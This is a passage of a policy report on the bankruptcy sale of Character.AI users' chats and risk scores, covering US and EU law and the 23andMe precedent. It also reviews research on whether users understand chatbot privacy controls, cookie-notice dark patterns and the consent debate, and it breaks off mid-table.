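The risk scores are inferred emotional data, and a buyer would receive them already attached to a profile. An advertiser or insurer could use them to find vulnerable people without reading the chats.

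According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America also wrote to the judge, naming data brokers, advertising technology companies and surveillance contractors as likely abusers of the logs. The federation added that the company holds voice recordings, photos and videos that users uploaded, and that users' chats are built into the models. A sale that left out every chat could therefore still give the buyer whatever the models had memorised.

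### The American rule

Section 363(b)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code restricts some sales of customer data. Congress added the restriction in 2005, after a dispute over Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' details and then tried to sell them when it failed in 2000. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 so that Toysmart would destroy the list. The rule works in steps:

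1. It applies only if the company gave people a privacy policy that prohibits passing their personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties.
2. That policy must have been in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy, which for Character.AI was 12 October 2026.
3. If so, the company may sell the information only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or with the court's approval.
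4. Before it approves an inconsistent sale, the court needs advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman and must hold a hearing. It has to consider the circumstances of the sale, and it can't approve the sale if someone has shown that it would break another law.

Under section 332, the court orders the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, to appoint an independent ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman tells the court how the sale would help or harm customers' privacy and what alternatives would reduce the harm, but can't veto the sale.

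The first step rewards vague drafting, because a company that firmly promised never to pass on its users' data has to justify a sale, while one that promised nothing is exempt from the rule.

The Code's definition of personally identifiable information is also narrow. It covers a name, home address, email address, home phone number, Social Security number or credit card number that someone gave the company to get a product or service for personal use. Other information about an identified person counts only if disclosing it would lead someone to contact or identify that person.

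Suppose the woman had told a Character.AI companion, "He moved out on Sunday." Her email address clearly falls within the definition, but that sentence is a doubtful case, and a risk score of 0.8 probably falls outside it. A company could therefore argue that once it removes names and addresses, it can sell the chats without any of these steps. The best answer to this argument comes from Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. She says that detailed chats over several months can identify people even without their names. Under the GDPR, the chat and the score would both count as personal data.

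### Whether the policy allowed a sale

The "Business Transfers" section of Character.AI's policy of 1 July 2026 states that the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with negotiating or closing a merger, asset sale or acquisition. In its reply to the court, the company argued that this clause permits the sale, so section 363(b)(1) doesn't require an ombudsman. It added that it was short of cash and couldn't support a much longer process.

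The US Trustee disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the objection, in which the Trustee called the clause ambiguous because it mentions only disclosing information, "not transfer or sell". The Trustee also noted that Character.AI had changed the policy while it was apparently looking for a buyer, and wanted the company to produce earlier versions and explain how it had told users about changes. The attorneys general also quoted the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

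The company has the stronger argument about the word "disclose". The clause covers the closing of a sale as well as the negotiations, and it is hard to see what the company would disclose at closing except the records the buyer is taking over. The phrase "certain information" is a much weaker basis for the sale, because few people would take it to mean every conversation they had ever had with a character.

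The change on 1 July looks less suspicious than the Trustee suggested, at least for this clause. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), published by anoni.net, found a version dated 27 August 2025 that already had a "Business Transfers" clause with the same key words. The service opened to the public in 2022, and people who joined then may have seen different terms. Under section 363(b)(1), however, only the policy in force on the filing date counts.

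Even a clear clause would only notify customers, not obtain their consent. Saubestre thinks the sale of their data should at least require them to opt in.

At a hearing on 30 October, the judge strongly encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The court later ordered the appointment of one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general. The ombudsman must report before the company sells anything. The order doesn't necessarily mean the judge found that the policy prohibits a sale, since the company had already said it might consent to an ombudsman.

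### The buyer's contract

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any buyer. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and advertising opt-outs that apply to the whole account. Another condition barred the buyer from training models on chats beyond what users had consented to, which is close to Kentucky's complaint about retroactive use. The template contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions.

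On 14 November, Character.AI chose a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bid for the app and its user data. The contract that the two companies signed on 16 November requires a court order letting users' chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The order must also free the buyer from liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale, and it may not impose duties that the buyer hasn't accepted.

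In the contract, Character.AI makes representations to the buyer about privacy consents, age checks and minors. A representation is a statement of fact by a seller, and a buyer can normally claim money back if it proves false. These representations expire when the sale closes, as they commonly do in bankruptcy sales, because the seller's money soon goes to its creditors. The expiry does users limited harm because they couldn't have enforced the representations anyway, but it leaves neither company with much financial reason to find out whether users really consented. A bigger problem for users is that the buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after the sale.

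The 42 attorneys general objected on 23 November that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on without telling users, the states or the court. They asked the judge to reject the terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. In EPIC's *AI Weekly*, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center compared bankruptcy to a get-out-of-jail-free card for a company's privacy obligations.

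A buyer's duties can come from statutes as well as from its contract. When a buyer takes over a business in bankruptcy, California's privacy act and Washington's My Health My Data Act do not treat the transfer of data as a sale, but only if the buyer complies with the act. A Californian could therefore still ask Smirks and Pangs to delete her chats, since a company with records on millions of people would almost certainly be large enough for the law to apply. People in states without such laws would depend on the old policy or on the judge's order. Saubestre believes the old policy would bind the buyer until users agreed to a change, but the attorneys general read the contract as freeing the buyer from the policy. The judge could settle this disagreement with one sentence in the order.

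He has already imposed one condition, approving the opening bid only if Character.AI revealed the bidder's backer, which the company had wanted to keep secret (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the bidder's designation, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The designation concerned who could open the bidding, so withdrawing the objections doesn't show that either approves of the sale.

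### What the company promised after the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the new owner would keep the platform running and would receive the records so that people could still reach their characters and chats. The company also promised not to transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the buyer.

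The first point is fair. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may want the sale to go through, since the platform might otherwise close. But a buyer can run an app and also use its chats for advertising or training, and the company's statement doesn't rule this out. The statement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but users would be safer if that commitment were in the final contract or the court's order.

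Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but the company has to know which users are minors. The states say it may have recorded many children's data as adult data. Some users have also turned 18 since they began using the service, so their adult accounts contain conversations from childhood. Under the wording of the company's statement, the account of a 19-year-old who told a character about self-harm at 15 could be transferred. In the statement, the company doesn't explain what will happen to the accounts it leaves out.

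The buyer will also get the models, whatever they learned from minors. For this reason Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built them and whether it had the right to use the data. The Consumer Federation's letter mentions that regulators have forced companies to delete models before. But a long pause could use up the money Character.AI has left. It would be more practical to approve the sale, forbid the buyer to train on the old chats, and require it to replace the current models by a fixed date.

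### The 23andMe sale

The closest precedent is 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt in March 2025 with DNA data on about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy was much clearer than Character.AI's. It said that customers' information might be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy, and that the policy would still apply to the new owner.

In 23andMe's bankruptcy, the ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, recommended asking customers for separate consent before a sale. Many states wanted the same, and Arizona and others filed *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), whose title describes the data as the customers' property. The judge did not require new consent. On 27 June 2025 he approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki.

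TTAM accepted conditions that customers could understand and use. It would follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data or withdraw from research at any time. It would email them before the sale closed, offer two years of identity theft monitoring, and set up a privacy advisory board. If TTAM were later sold or went bankrupt, the genetic data could go only to a US organisation that adopted the same policies.

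| | 23andMe (2025) | Character.AI (as of 5 December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | DNA and health information | Chats, profiles, IP addresses, risk scores |
| **Policy on a sale** | Warned that information might be "sold or transferred"; policy continues | "May disclose certain information" |
| **Buyer** | Nonprofit under the company's co-founder | Company formed the day before its selection |
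| **Fresh consent** | Recommended by the ombudsman; not required | Contract calls for an order that none is needed |
| **Buyer's promises to users** | Existing policy, deletion, limits on resale | None in the November contract; general assurance after the auction |

The states had a stronger legal position in 2025 than they have now, because several have laws that specifically protect genetic data, and they still couldn't stop the 23andMe sale. So Judge Shannon is unlikely to require opt-in consent from 21 million people. The conditions placed on the 23andMe sale seem a more realistic goal. The limit on resale matters most, because Smirks and Pangs may not be the last owner.

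23andMe customers also had time to act, and by June 2025 about 1.9 million of them, or roughly 13%, had asked the company to delete their data. That is a high share for a privacy setting, and it suggests that a sale makes some people reconsider consent they gave years earlier.

### European users

The attorneys general represent only Americans, but Character.AI also has users elsewhere. The company told the court in its reply that people in the UK and EU can opt out of model training. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It has no special rule for bankruptcies, so its ordinary rules determine which data can be transferred.

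The effect on users' consent depends on how the company is sold. If an investor buys its shares, the same company still holds the data and users' consent remains in place. Character.AI is selling its assets, so the records would pass to a different company. That transfer is a use of personal data, and both seller and buyer need a legal ground for it.

Consent given to Character.AI would not be enough for Smirks and Pangs to use people's chats. The EDPB's guidelines require a company that asks for consent to name every other organisation that will rely on it. Smirks and Pangs did not exist until 13 November 2026, so nobody could have consented to its use of their chats before then.

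For ordinary data, the two companies could probably rely on legitimate interests. Users would expect their accounts to keep working under a new owner, particularly if they heard about the sale in advance and had a chance to object. Health data also needs an Article 9 exception. Under the joint guidance of Germany's data protection authorities on asset sales, a seller needs explicit consent to pass special category data to the buyer. Because of the 2023 ruling against Meta, this requirement could cover a whole chat history that mentions antidepressants once.

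A US bankruptcy court order allowing the data to be transferred without further consent would settle the matter under US bankruptcy law, but it would not provide a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR or an exception under Article 9.

A lawful transfer of the Dublin woman's chats might go as follows. Before the sale closed, Character.AI would tell her who the buyer was and what it planned to do with her conversations. She could move everything, move her account and characters without the old chats, or delete everything. If she didn't answer, Character.AI would leave the chats out of the transfer and erase them. The buyer would have to let her keep using the app whichever she chose, or her consent would not be freely given. Within a month of receiving her data, the buyer would also have to give her the information that Article 14 requires, including where it got the data.

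If selling the conversations required opt-in consent, many people would never answer the request, so the buyer would get less data and might pay less. Creditors would bear that loss, and they may include families who have sued over their children's deaths. This is a real objection, but being owed money doesn't give creditors a right to a stranger's account of her marriage.

A European regulator could fine the buyer or order it to erase the data, but either would be hard to enforce if the buyer is a new American company with no European office or assets. During the 23andMe case, the British and Canadian regulators wrote to the US Trustee to insist that their laws still applied. No comparable letter has appeared among the main filings in Delaware.

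The company expects to close the sale around 31 December and has reminded users that they can export their data and delete their accounts. A user who does both in early December has the best chance of keeping her chats out of the transfer, although backup copies and any characters she published may still go to the buyer.

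## Whether people can use the privacy settings

A Character.AI user who wants to export her chats and delete her account before a sale has to know that both options exist, understand what each does and believe that it works. The same goes for training switches, temporary chats and memory controls. If users don't understand a setting, a company can infer very little about their wishes when they leave it unchanged.

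In 2026, Kwesi and colleagues studied whether people who turn to chatbots for emotional support can use the privacy settings. They first identified the controls that consumer apps offer, then asked users what difference each one would make.

### Nine controls in 87 apps

The researchers searched Apple's App Store in August and September 2025 for ten terms, such as "chatbot" and "AI assistant", and found 568 listings. After they dropped duplicates, apps without a free version, and apps with few reviews or no recent update, 344 remained. They examined the most popular tenth of these, then random batches. The first batch added one new kind of control and the next two added none, so they stopped at 87 apps.

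They found nine controls, excluding any that only paying customers could use. The list shows which controls exist somewhere on the market, but not how many menus a user has to open to reach each one.

The survey included 354 US adults who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month. Their average age was 43, about three-quarters used ChatGPT, and 61% had received mental health care at some point. Participants were asked to imagine considering a new chatbot for help with anxiety, low mood or relationship trouble, whichever they were most likely to bring to a chatbot. Each person saw four of the nine controls, one at a time, each described in a sentence modelled on the wording of real apps.

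Participants rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they expected it to be. The seven-point scale ran from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase", with "neither" in the middle. Answers varied greatly with the type of control but not measurably with the type of problem. The table gives the odds ratios for willingness and protection.

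| Control | What the user can do | Willingness | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete conversation | Permanently delete chosen chats | 1 (comparison) | 1 (comparison) |
| Delete account and data | Delete the account and everything stored | 1.07* | 1.11* |
| Anonymous chat | Keep a chat out of the account history | 0.71* | 0.62 |
| No login required | Use the chatbot without an account | 0.46 | 0.38 |
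| Sharing controls | Choose whether chats are private or public | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Memory switch | Stop the chatbot recalling past chats | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Two-step login | Require a code or fingerprint as well as a password | 0.40 | 1.05* |
| Training opt-out | Choose whether chats train the model | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Local processing | Choose whether the AI runs on the device or on a server | 0.25 | 0.35 |

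\* Not reliably different from deleting a conversation.

### What the ratios compare

Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter as many people liked the control. If 80 out of 100 ratings for deletion were above the neutral midpoint, the odds would be 80 to 20, or 4. A quarter of that is 1, or 50 to 50, so 50 out of 100 ratings for the other control would be above the midpoint. The statistical model assumes that the same odds ratio holds at every point on the scale.

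The ratings and the ratios also make different comparisons. Participants rated each control by comparing a chatbot that had it with one that didn't. The ratios compare each control's ratings with those for deleting a conversation, which the researchers chose as the baseline because it was the most common control in the apps. The paper also gives each ratio's logarithm as a coefficient, which is negative when the ratio is below 1. A negative coefficient therefore shows that participants rated a control lower than deletion, but it doesn't by itself show that the control put anyone off.

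The model's published estimates imply that, for a typical participant considering local processing, the least popular control, roughly 47% of willingness ratings would be above neutral, 38% neutral and 15% below. For deletion, the figures would be roughly 78%, 18% and 4%. These are estimates for one kind of participant, not counts of real answers, but they suggest that even local processing discouraged only a minority. Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write that a control "reduced" willingness, but this is true only in comparison with deletion.

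The training opt-out came closer to discouraging people. The same calculation implies that about 35% of ratings would show a stronger feeling of protection and 25% a weaker one. The researchers' explanation for the weaker ratings is that the switch alerted many people to a practice they hadn't considered, so participants were partly rating the news that companies train on chats. The scenario didn't say whether training was on by default or what a chatbot without the switch would do, and participants may have made different assumptions. A company that looked only at the scores might decide to hide the option, even though users were objecting to the training.

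### Why people hesitated

Many participants didn't know what some controls did. In their written answers, 33 people were confused by local processing. One thought it meant picking up a conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. Only 4% of those who saw this control had used it for an emotional conversation, compared with 14% for the training opt-out and 46% for deleting a conversation. Another 22 people assumed that a chatbot running on their own device would be less capable, which is a reasonable guess because phones can usually run only smaller models.

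Some participants couldn't tell whether training on their chats would improve only their own chatbot or everyone's. This confusion could matter a great deal for consent, because a user who believes that training teaches her own companion to know her better has a reason to leave it on, and the more attached she is, the stronger the reason. Others feared that their words would turn up in strangers' conversations whatever they chose. That fear has some basis, although the risk for any one chat is probably small. Another 24 people understood the practice well enough but resented that the company was getting something valuable from their distress for free.

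Participants rated two-step login as protective as deletion but were much less willing to use it. Those who liked it were often thinking of someone close to them, such as a "snoopy spouse" or relatives who knew the phone's passcode. A smaller group of 22 objected to the effort. One wrote that logging in "takes up a lot more energy when you're depressed", and another that people with anxiety need help immediately.

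People also disagreed about accounts in general. Of the participants, 121 saw an account as a way to keep others out, while 110 felt safer if nothing connected the chats to their name. One participant said they would refuse to use a chatbot with two-step login because it could legally tie the conversation to a person. No single default can suit both groups, because someone whose partner searches her phone needs the extra login step, while someone worried about a court order may prefer to have no account.

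Controls that protected privacy could also make the chatbot seem less useful. The option to use it without logging in was rated lowest for expected helpfulness (odds ratio 0.29) because people thought a chatbot that didn't know them would give generic answers. The memory switch was rated about the same as deletion. Participants worried about what the chatbot might remember, but they didn't want to explain their lives from the beginning every time.

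Deletion was popular partly because it spared users from coming across their own worst moments later. Fifty participants gave this reason for liking anonymous chats or deletion, and one dreaded a "cringe archive". Deleting a chat from the visible history is enough for this purpose, even if copies remain on a server. It gives less protection against the provider, because a reviewer may have read the chat or a model may have trained on it before the user deletes it. Participants gave their highest ratings to deletion, whose effect they could see, and rated a training opt-out far lower, although an opt-out can prevent a model from training on their chats.

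About a third of the sample (121 people) doubted that privacy controls would work as promised, and 59 people (16.7%) thought that no control gave meaningful protection. One of them wrote, "Protection is just a word, not a guarantee." Their doubts are reasonable, because users can't inspect a company's servers, and in 2025 a court order made OpenAI keep chats that people had deleted. These doubts also make unchanged settings unreliable evidence of agreement. People who think the controls are useless will leave them alone, as will people who are happy with the defaults, and the company's records will look the same for both.

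### What imagined choices can show

Participants took a paid 17-minute survey about an imaginary chatbot. None of them had to find or change a setting, or decide in actual use whether to bother with a login code. The researchers acknowledge that people in real distress may choose differently. The sample also excluded people who avoid chatbots because of privacy worries, and Europeans, whose rights are different.

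The survey may understate confusion among ordinary users, who aren't tested on what a setting means. After each scenario, participants had to pick the right definition of the control from a list, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks.

Privacy researchers have long disputed whether stated preferences predict behaviour. People often say they care about privacy and then give their data away, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. Kwesi and colleagues defend their method by citing a review of many studies that found no significant difference between people's privacy intentions and their behaviour. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) reports an online field experiment and attributes the apparent inconsistency to "structural uncertainty" about risk. On this view, people act as they do because they cannot tell how great the danger is, not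 because they are hypocritical.

In the survey's scenarios, participants had to assume that each control was available exactly as described, but real users can't be sure of this. If Cofone is right, that difference is important, and the survey is better evidence of which controls people understand and prefer than of how many would use them.

### Experiments with cookie notices

Earlier experiments on websites recorded people's real choices about a much less intimate matter, the notices that ask permission to use cookies. Cookies are small files that let a site or an advertiser recognise a visitor.

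In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) recorded how 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website responded to different cookie notices over four months. One notice listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. Among visitors who made a choice, 83.55% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% when they were empty. A company that supplies cookie notices gave the researchers its own figures from about 2,000 websites, which showed a similar gap of 98.84% against 5.59%.

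The website rotated the versions among its visitors, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about cookies. Neither percentage measures what people wanted. Most visitors were probably trying to get rid of the notice, and the median visitor took between four and eight seconds to respond. Of 61 people who had clicked on a notice and later answered a short survey, 44 said they clicked because the notice annoyed them. Of 94 who explained what they thought "Decline" would do, 28 expected it to block access to the website. Adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on whether people responded.

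The GDPR's rule against pre-ticked boxes doesn't apply to providers that leave training on by default under a legal ground other than consent. The cookie results suggest that such defaults will determine whether many users' data is used for training. If a provider announced that 90% of its users allowed training, that figure would mostly reflect the provider's default setting.

Hiding the option to refuse has a smaller but still considerable effect. Burying or omitting it is a common dark pattern, an interface design that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the cookie notices of 680 popular UK websites and found that only 11.8% met three basic legal requirements: a clear act of consent, no pre-ticked boxes, and a refusal as easy as acceptance. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere.

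They then tested eight designs on 40 people in the United States, using a browser extension that inserted notices into the websites the participants normally visited. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The group was small and mostly students, some from one researcher's network, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

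People chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers, the most discouraging result for anyone who favours separate consent for separate uses. About 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page, and Nouwens and colleagues concluded that anything people had to click or scroll to reach "might as well not exist". They suggest that people could delegate detailed choices, for example to browser software or a knowledgeable friend, and don't recommend abolishing those choices.

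A cookie notice interrupts the visitor, while the settings for training and memory are usually in a menu that nobody has to open. Chatbot users may take more care over what they confide than over cookies, but it would be surprising if they used these settings more often than cookie controls without being prompted.

Research of this kind has had some influence on legislation. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the field, it did not lead to changes in the GDPR itself, but the EU's newer Digital Services Act explicitly restricts dark patterns. That restriction is of limited use here because it applies to online platforms and excludes practices the GDPR already covers. Data protection authorities are still mainly responsible for dealing with misleading consent screens in companion apps.

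### When control makes people say more

Privacy settings that people understand and trust can affect what they disclose. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) described a control paradox, in which people who feel in control of releasing information may reveal more of it, even when the risk has increased. They compared this to drivers who become more reckless when they wear seat belts.

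In their first experiment, 132 students filled in a survey for a planned campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The random draw halved the chance of exposure but meant that students no longer decided whether their profiles were published. Students who were certain of publication answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, while those facing the draw answered 61.5%. Both groups wrote answers of about equal length to the open questions, which makes it less likely that the second group answered fewer questions because they made less effort for a smaller expected audience.

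A second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if lecturers as well as students could see the profiles. When publication was certain, the wider audience made much less difference. Thinking about the decision to publish seems to have distracted the students from who would read the profiles.

The third experiment comes closest to a consent screen. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about topics such as stealing and drug use, for publication in a research bulletin. In one group, answering a question automatically meant allowing its publication. Other groups had to tick a box to allow publication, either one for all their answers or one for each. A single box raised the share of answers released for publication by about 25 percentage points, and separate boxes raised it by about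 36. One group also had to decide whether to release their gender, age and country of birth, which makes people much easier to identify, and every student in that group agreed.

These were small groups of students at a North American university, and they were deciding whether other people could read their answers, not whether a company could store or reuse them. In the first two experiments, "control" also meant little more than certainty about what would happen. Even so, the third result raises a difficulty for granular consent, because students disclosed the most when they had the most detailed choices. They were still better off with the choice than without it, since each of them could have left the boxes empty. But they had no say over what readers would do with the answers afterwards, and Brandimarte and colleagues argue that people overlook this when they concentrate on the decision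 to release information.

Something similar may happen with chatbots. In the survey of emotional support users, 116 people said that privacy controls, and deletion in particular, would let them be more open or honest. This may be good for them, since being open is much of the reason for confiding in anyone. It becomes a problem when the controls protect them less than they believe. Suppose the woman in Dublin describes her marriage in detail because she can delete the chat in the morning. If a reviewer could see it before then, she is more exposed than she would have been without the delete button.

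### Private chats on a public feed

Sharing controls scored poorly partly because 35 participants feared publishing a chat by accident, through a wrong tap or a software fault. Shortly before, in June 2025, journalists had noticed people posting very personal conversations to the public "Discover" feed in Meta's AI app. According to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025), the posts included confessions, medical information and legal problems, and some users seemed to think that the Share button saved a chat privately.

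Digit.fyi reported Meta as saying that chats are private by default and appear on the feed only if the user chooses to share them. Campaigners blamed the design in a Mozilla Foundation petition, *Meta* (2025), saying that the app had no clear icons or familiar cues to show that a chat was going public, and too little friction to stop people oversharing. By 3 July the petition had more than 10,000 signatures, and Meta had responded to the foundation.

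The number of people who posted by mistake is unknown, because observers mostly had to guess from the content. Some may have wanted an audience, but it is hard to believe that many would knowingly publish medical questions under an account that others could recognise.

The case illustrates the gap between satisfying the rules for consent and knowingly authorising something. Users pressed a button marked Share, which a company could call a clear affirmative action, but if they thought they were saving the chat, they had not agreed to publish it. The ChatGPT users who made shared conversations discoverable were in a similar position. In both cases an ordinary word had a consequence users didn't expect. A preview of the public page, with the user's name on it, would probably have prevented many of the mistakes.

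### Designs that researchers have tested

One approach is to let people review a conversation before they share it. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, built a chatbot that interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job applications and interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely. A second group could also edit it, with software that highlighted identifying details, such as names, dates and employers, and offered to replace each one with a label or a vaguer phrase. For example, "I graduated in 2020" could become "I graduated recently". A third group could not edit the transcript.

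| Result | No editing | Free editing | Editing with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details per message at the end | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change from the original transcript | None | 2.6% more | 41.2% fewer |
| Participants who removed some | None | 22.6% | 71.2% |

Free editing failed because people used it mainly to correct typing errors or add to their answers, and a few of the additions made them easier to identify. The suggestions showed people what to look for and let them make each change with one click. Answers from the group given suggestions were about as relevant, clear and specific as those from the other groups.

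The tool did not make people better at judging their own privacy. Both editing groups felt equally in control and confident about what they had shared, although one had removed far more than the other. With the suggestions, the quarter of participants who had revealed the most removed 36% of their identifying details, while the quarter who had revealed the least removed 62%.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the editing groups to share their original transcripts too, with a guarantee of confidentiality. Everyone agreed, although they could have refused and still received full payment. They may reasonably have trusted university researchers, but some of them shared an employer's name they had just removed. A provider could offer careful editing tools and then undo much of their benefit by asking for the originals.

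It is also unclear how far the results apply to emotional conversations. Almost all the edits were in the early questions about education and work, where names and dates are common, rather than the later questions about attitudes. The software looked for names, dates and similar details, so it could miss a story that friends would recognise. It also had to send the whole transcript to a language model to make its suggestions, and a companion app that did this would again be analysing emotional chats to protect them.

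Just-in-time warnings appear before a user sends a message. In 2025, Jijie Zhou and colleagues described Rescriber, a browser extension that finds personal information in a draft message to a chatbot and helps the user remove it. In a study with 12 people, it reduced unnecessary disclosure, though users' trust depended on how thoroughly and consistently it detected personal information. The study was too small to show whether the effect would last once the novelty wore off. Li and colleagues held back their own controls until the end of the interview so that warnings wouldn't affect what people said, and they note that reminders during a chat could have a chilling effect. This is a serious drawback in emotional conversations, because someone who has just managed to type that she can't cope might delete the sentence if a warning about health data appears under it.

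**Consent explained by a chatbot.** A chatbot can take people through a long consent form and answer their questions. Ziang Xiao and colleagues tested this in 2023 for consent to an online research study. Compared with an ordinary form, the chatbot got people to read the material better and gave them a stronger sense of agency. The study covered one decision in a research setting, where an ethics board had approved the form and the chatbot had no relationship with the participant. A companion does have a relationship with its user, so if Mira used a chatbot to explain its privacy choices, that chatbot should be separate from the companion and answer from approved text.

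Spoken consent is useful for voice assistants because they may have no screen. Amazon's Alexa lets users approve some data sharing aloud, without opening an app on their phone. William Seymour and colleagues have argued that this undermines informed consent, because users have only about eight seconds to answer and can't go back over what the assistant said. In 2023 they asked experts what spoken consent should require. The recommendations included asking users to make fewer decisions and taking account of whether they can opt out. The study collected expert opinion and did not test whether the recommendations improved users' understanding.

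A spoken "yes" may suit a narrow, immediate question, such as whether the assistant may remember tomorrow's counselling appointment. Using emotional data for training is harder to explain in a sentence, and a recording of a user agreeing while she is upset would be poor evidence that she understood it. The assistant could send the training question to her phone and treat the answer as "no" until she replies.

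Wording may be the easiest thing to improve. Kwesi and colleagues recommend describing what a setting achieves rather than how it works, so that "local-only processing" becomes "Your conversations never leave your device", with technical detail for those who want it. They also suggest showing people what the company holds before and after a deletion. They didn't test these changes, since their survey used the language of existing apps. Clearer wording also helps only if it is accurate. A training switch labelled "Use my chats to improve the AI for everyone" would at least correct users' belief that their chats train only their own companion.

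Participants in the interviews by Cao and colleagues wanted more control over when and how a chatbot expresses empathy, as well as safer handling of their data. A tone setting would let a user choose plainer replies for practical questions and warmer ones when she wanted comfort. Since people disclose more to a chatbot that seems to understand them, it might protect some users better than another privacy option, though it would need testing with people who are looking for support.

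## Whether consent can protect emotional data

Clearer labels and better menus help people choose, but many legal scholars doubt that choices can protect people, however well companies present them. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, writes that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves". Others want to repair consent, and even its critics worry about what would replace it.

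### The case for consent

The case for consent starts from the fact that people want different things kept private. A widower may want his companion chatbot to remember everything he says about his wife, while his daughter may want her own to forget each conversation. A single rule for both would be wrong for one of them. Each is normally the best judge of what matters to them, and a choice lets them act on that judgement.

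Consent also changes what others may rightly do. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, cites the philosopher Heidi Hurd's example of consent turning a trespass into a dinner party. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, call consent indispensable to any legal order that values self-direction, but they doubt that it still works where power and information are very unequal.

Hardly anyone disputes that people value their data differently, and Solove accepts that some gladly trade theirs for discounts or free services. Critics question whether people can judge what they are agreeing to and whether a choice lets them act on their judgement. The case for consent also assumes that a choice mainly affects the person who makes it.

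### Can people judge what they agree to?

Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he can't tell whether he should use a smart doorbell. To find out, he would have to question the company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms, and examine its algorithms and the data about other people used to train them. People also weigh an immediate benefit against a distant, vague harm. Someone who confides in a chatbot gets comfort within seconds, while any harm may come years later.

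A company that wants to explain how it will use the data may be unable to, because it may not yet know. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) make this argument in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. They also describe what they call the transparency paradox, in which a notice simple enough to read leaves out details that matter, and one that includes them would confuse even experts.

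The usual reply is that people make valid decisions without knowing how things will turn out. A patient can't know whether an operation will succeed, but she knows what the surgeon is going to do. The reply works only where the company's actions are equally definite. A user can give informed consent to "remember my break-up until I delete it", even if she later regrets it, but not to "use my chats to improve our services", because nobody has decided what that includes. The objection that users can't foresee the consequences is therefore strong against open-ended requests and much weaker against narrow ones.

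*Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (Frischmann and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes to repair consent by shifting the burden of proof to companies. Under its standard of "demonstrably informed consent", a company would need reliable evidence that a person understood the important terms, and a click would not be enough.

They and two colleagues tested the idea in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026). They asked 293 parents of young children to read a learning website's privacy policy in one of six formats and then answer six questions about it. Parents passed if they got at least five right. In some formats, parents who failed could review the policy and try once more, and only those who passed could consent. The table shows three of the formats.

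| | Plain text | Plain text, then timed slides | Short timed pages with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed first time** | 17.4% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
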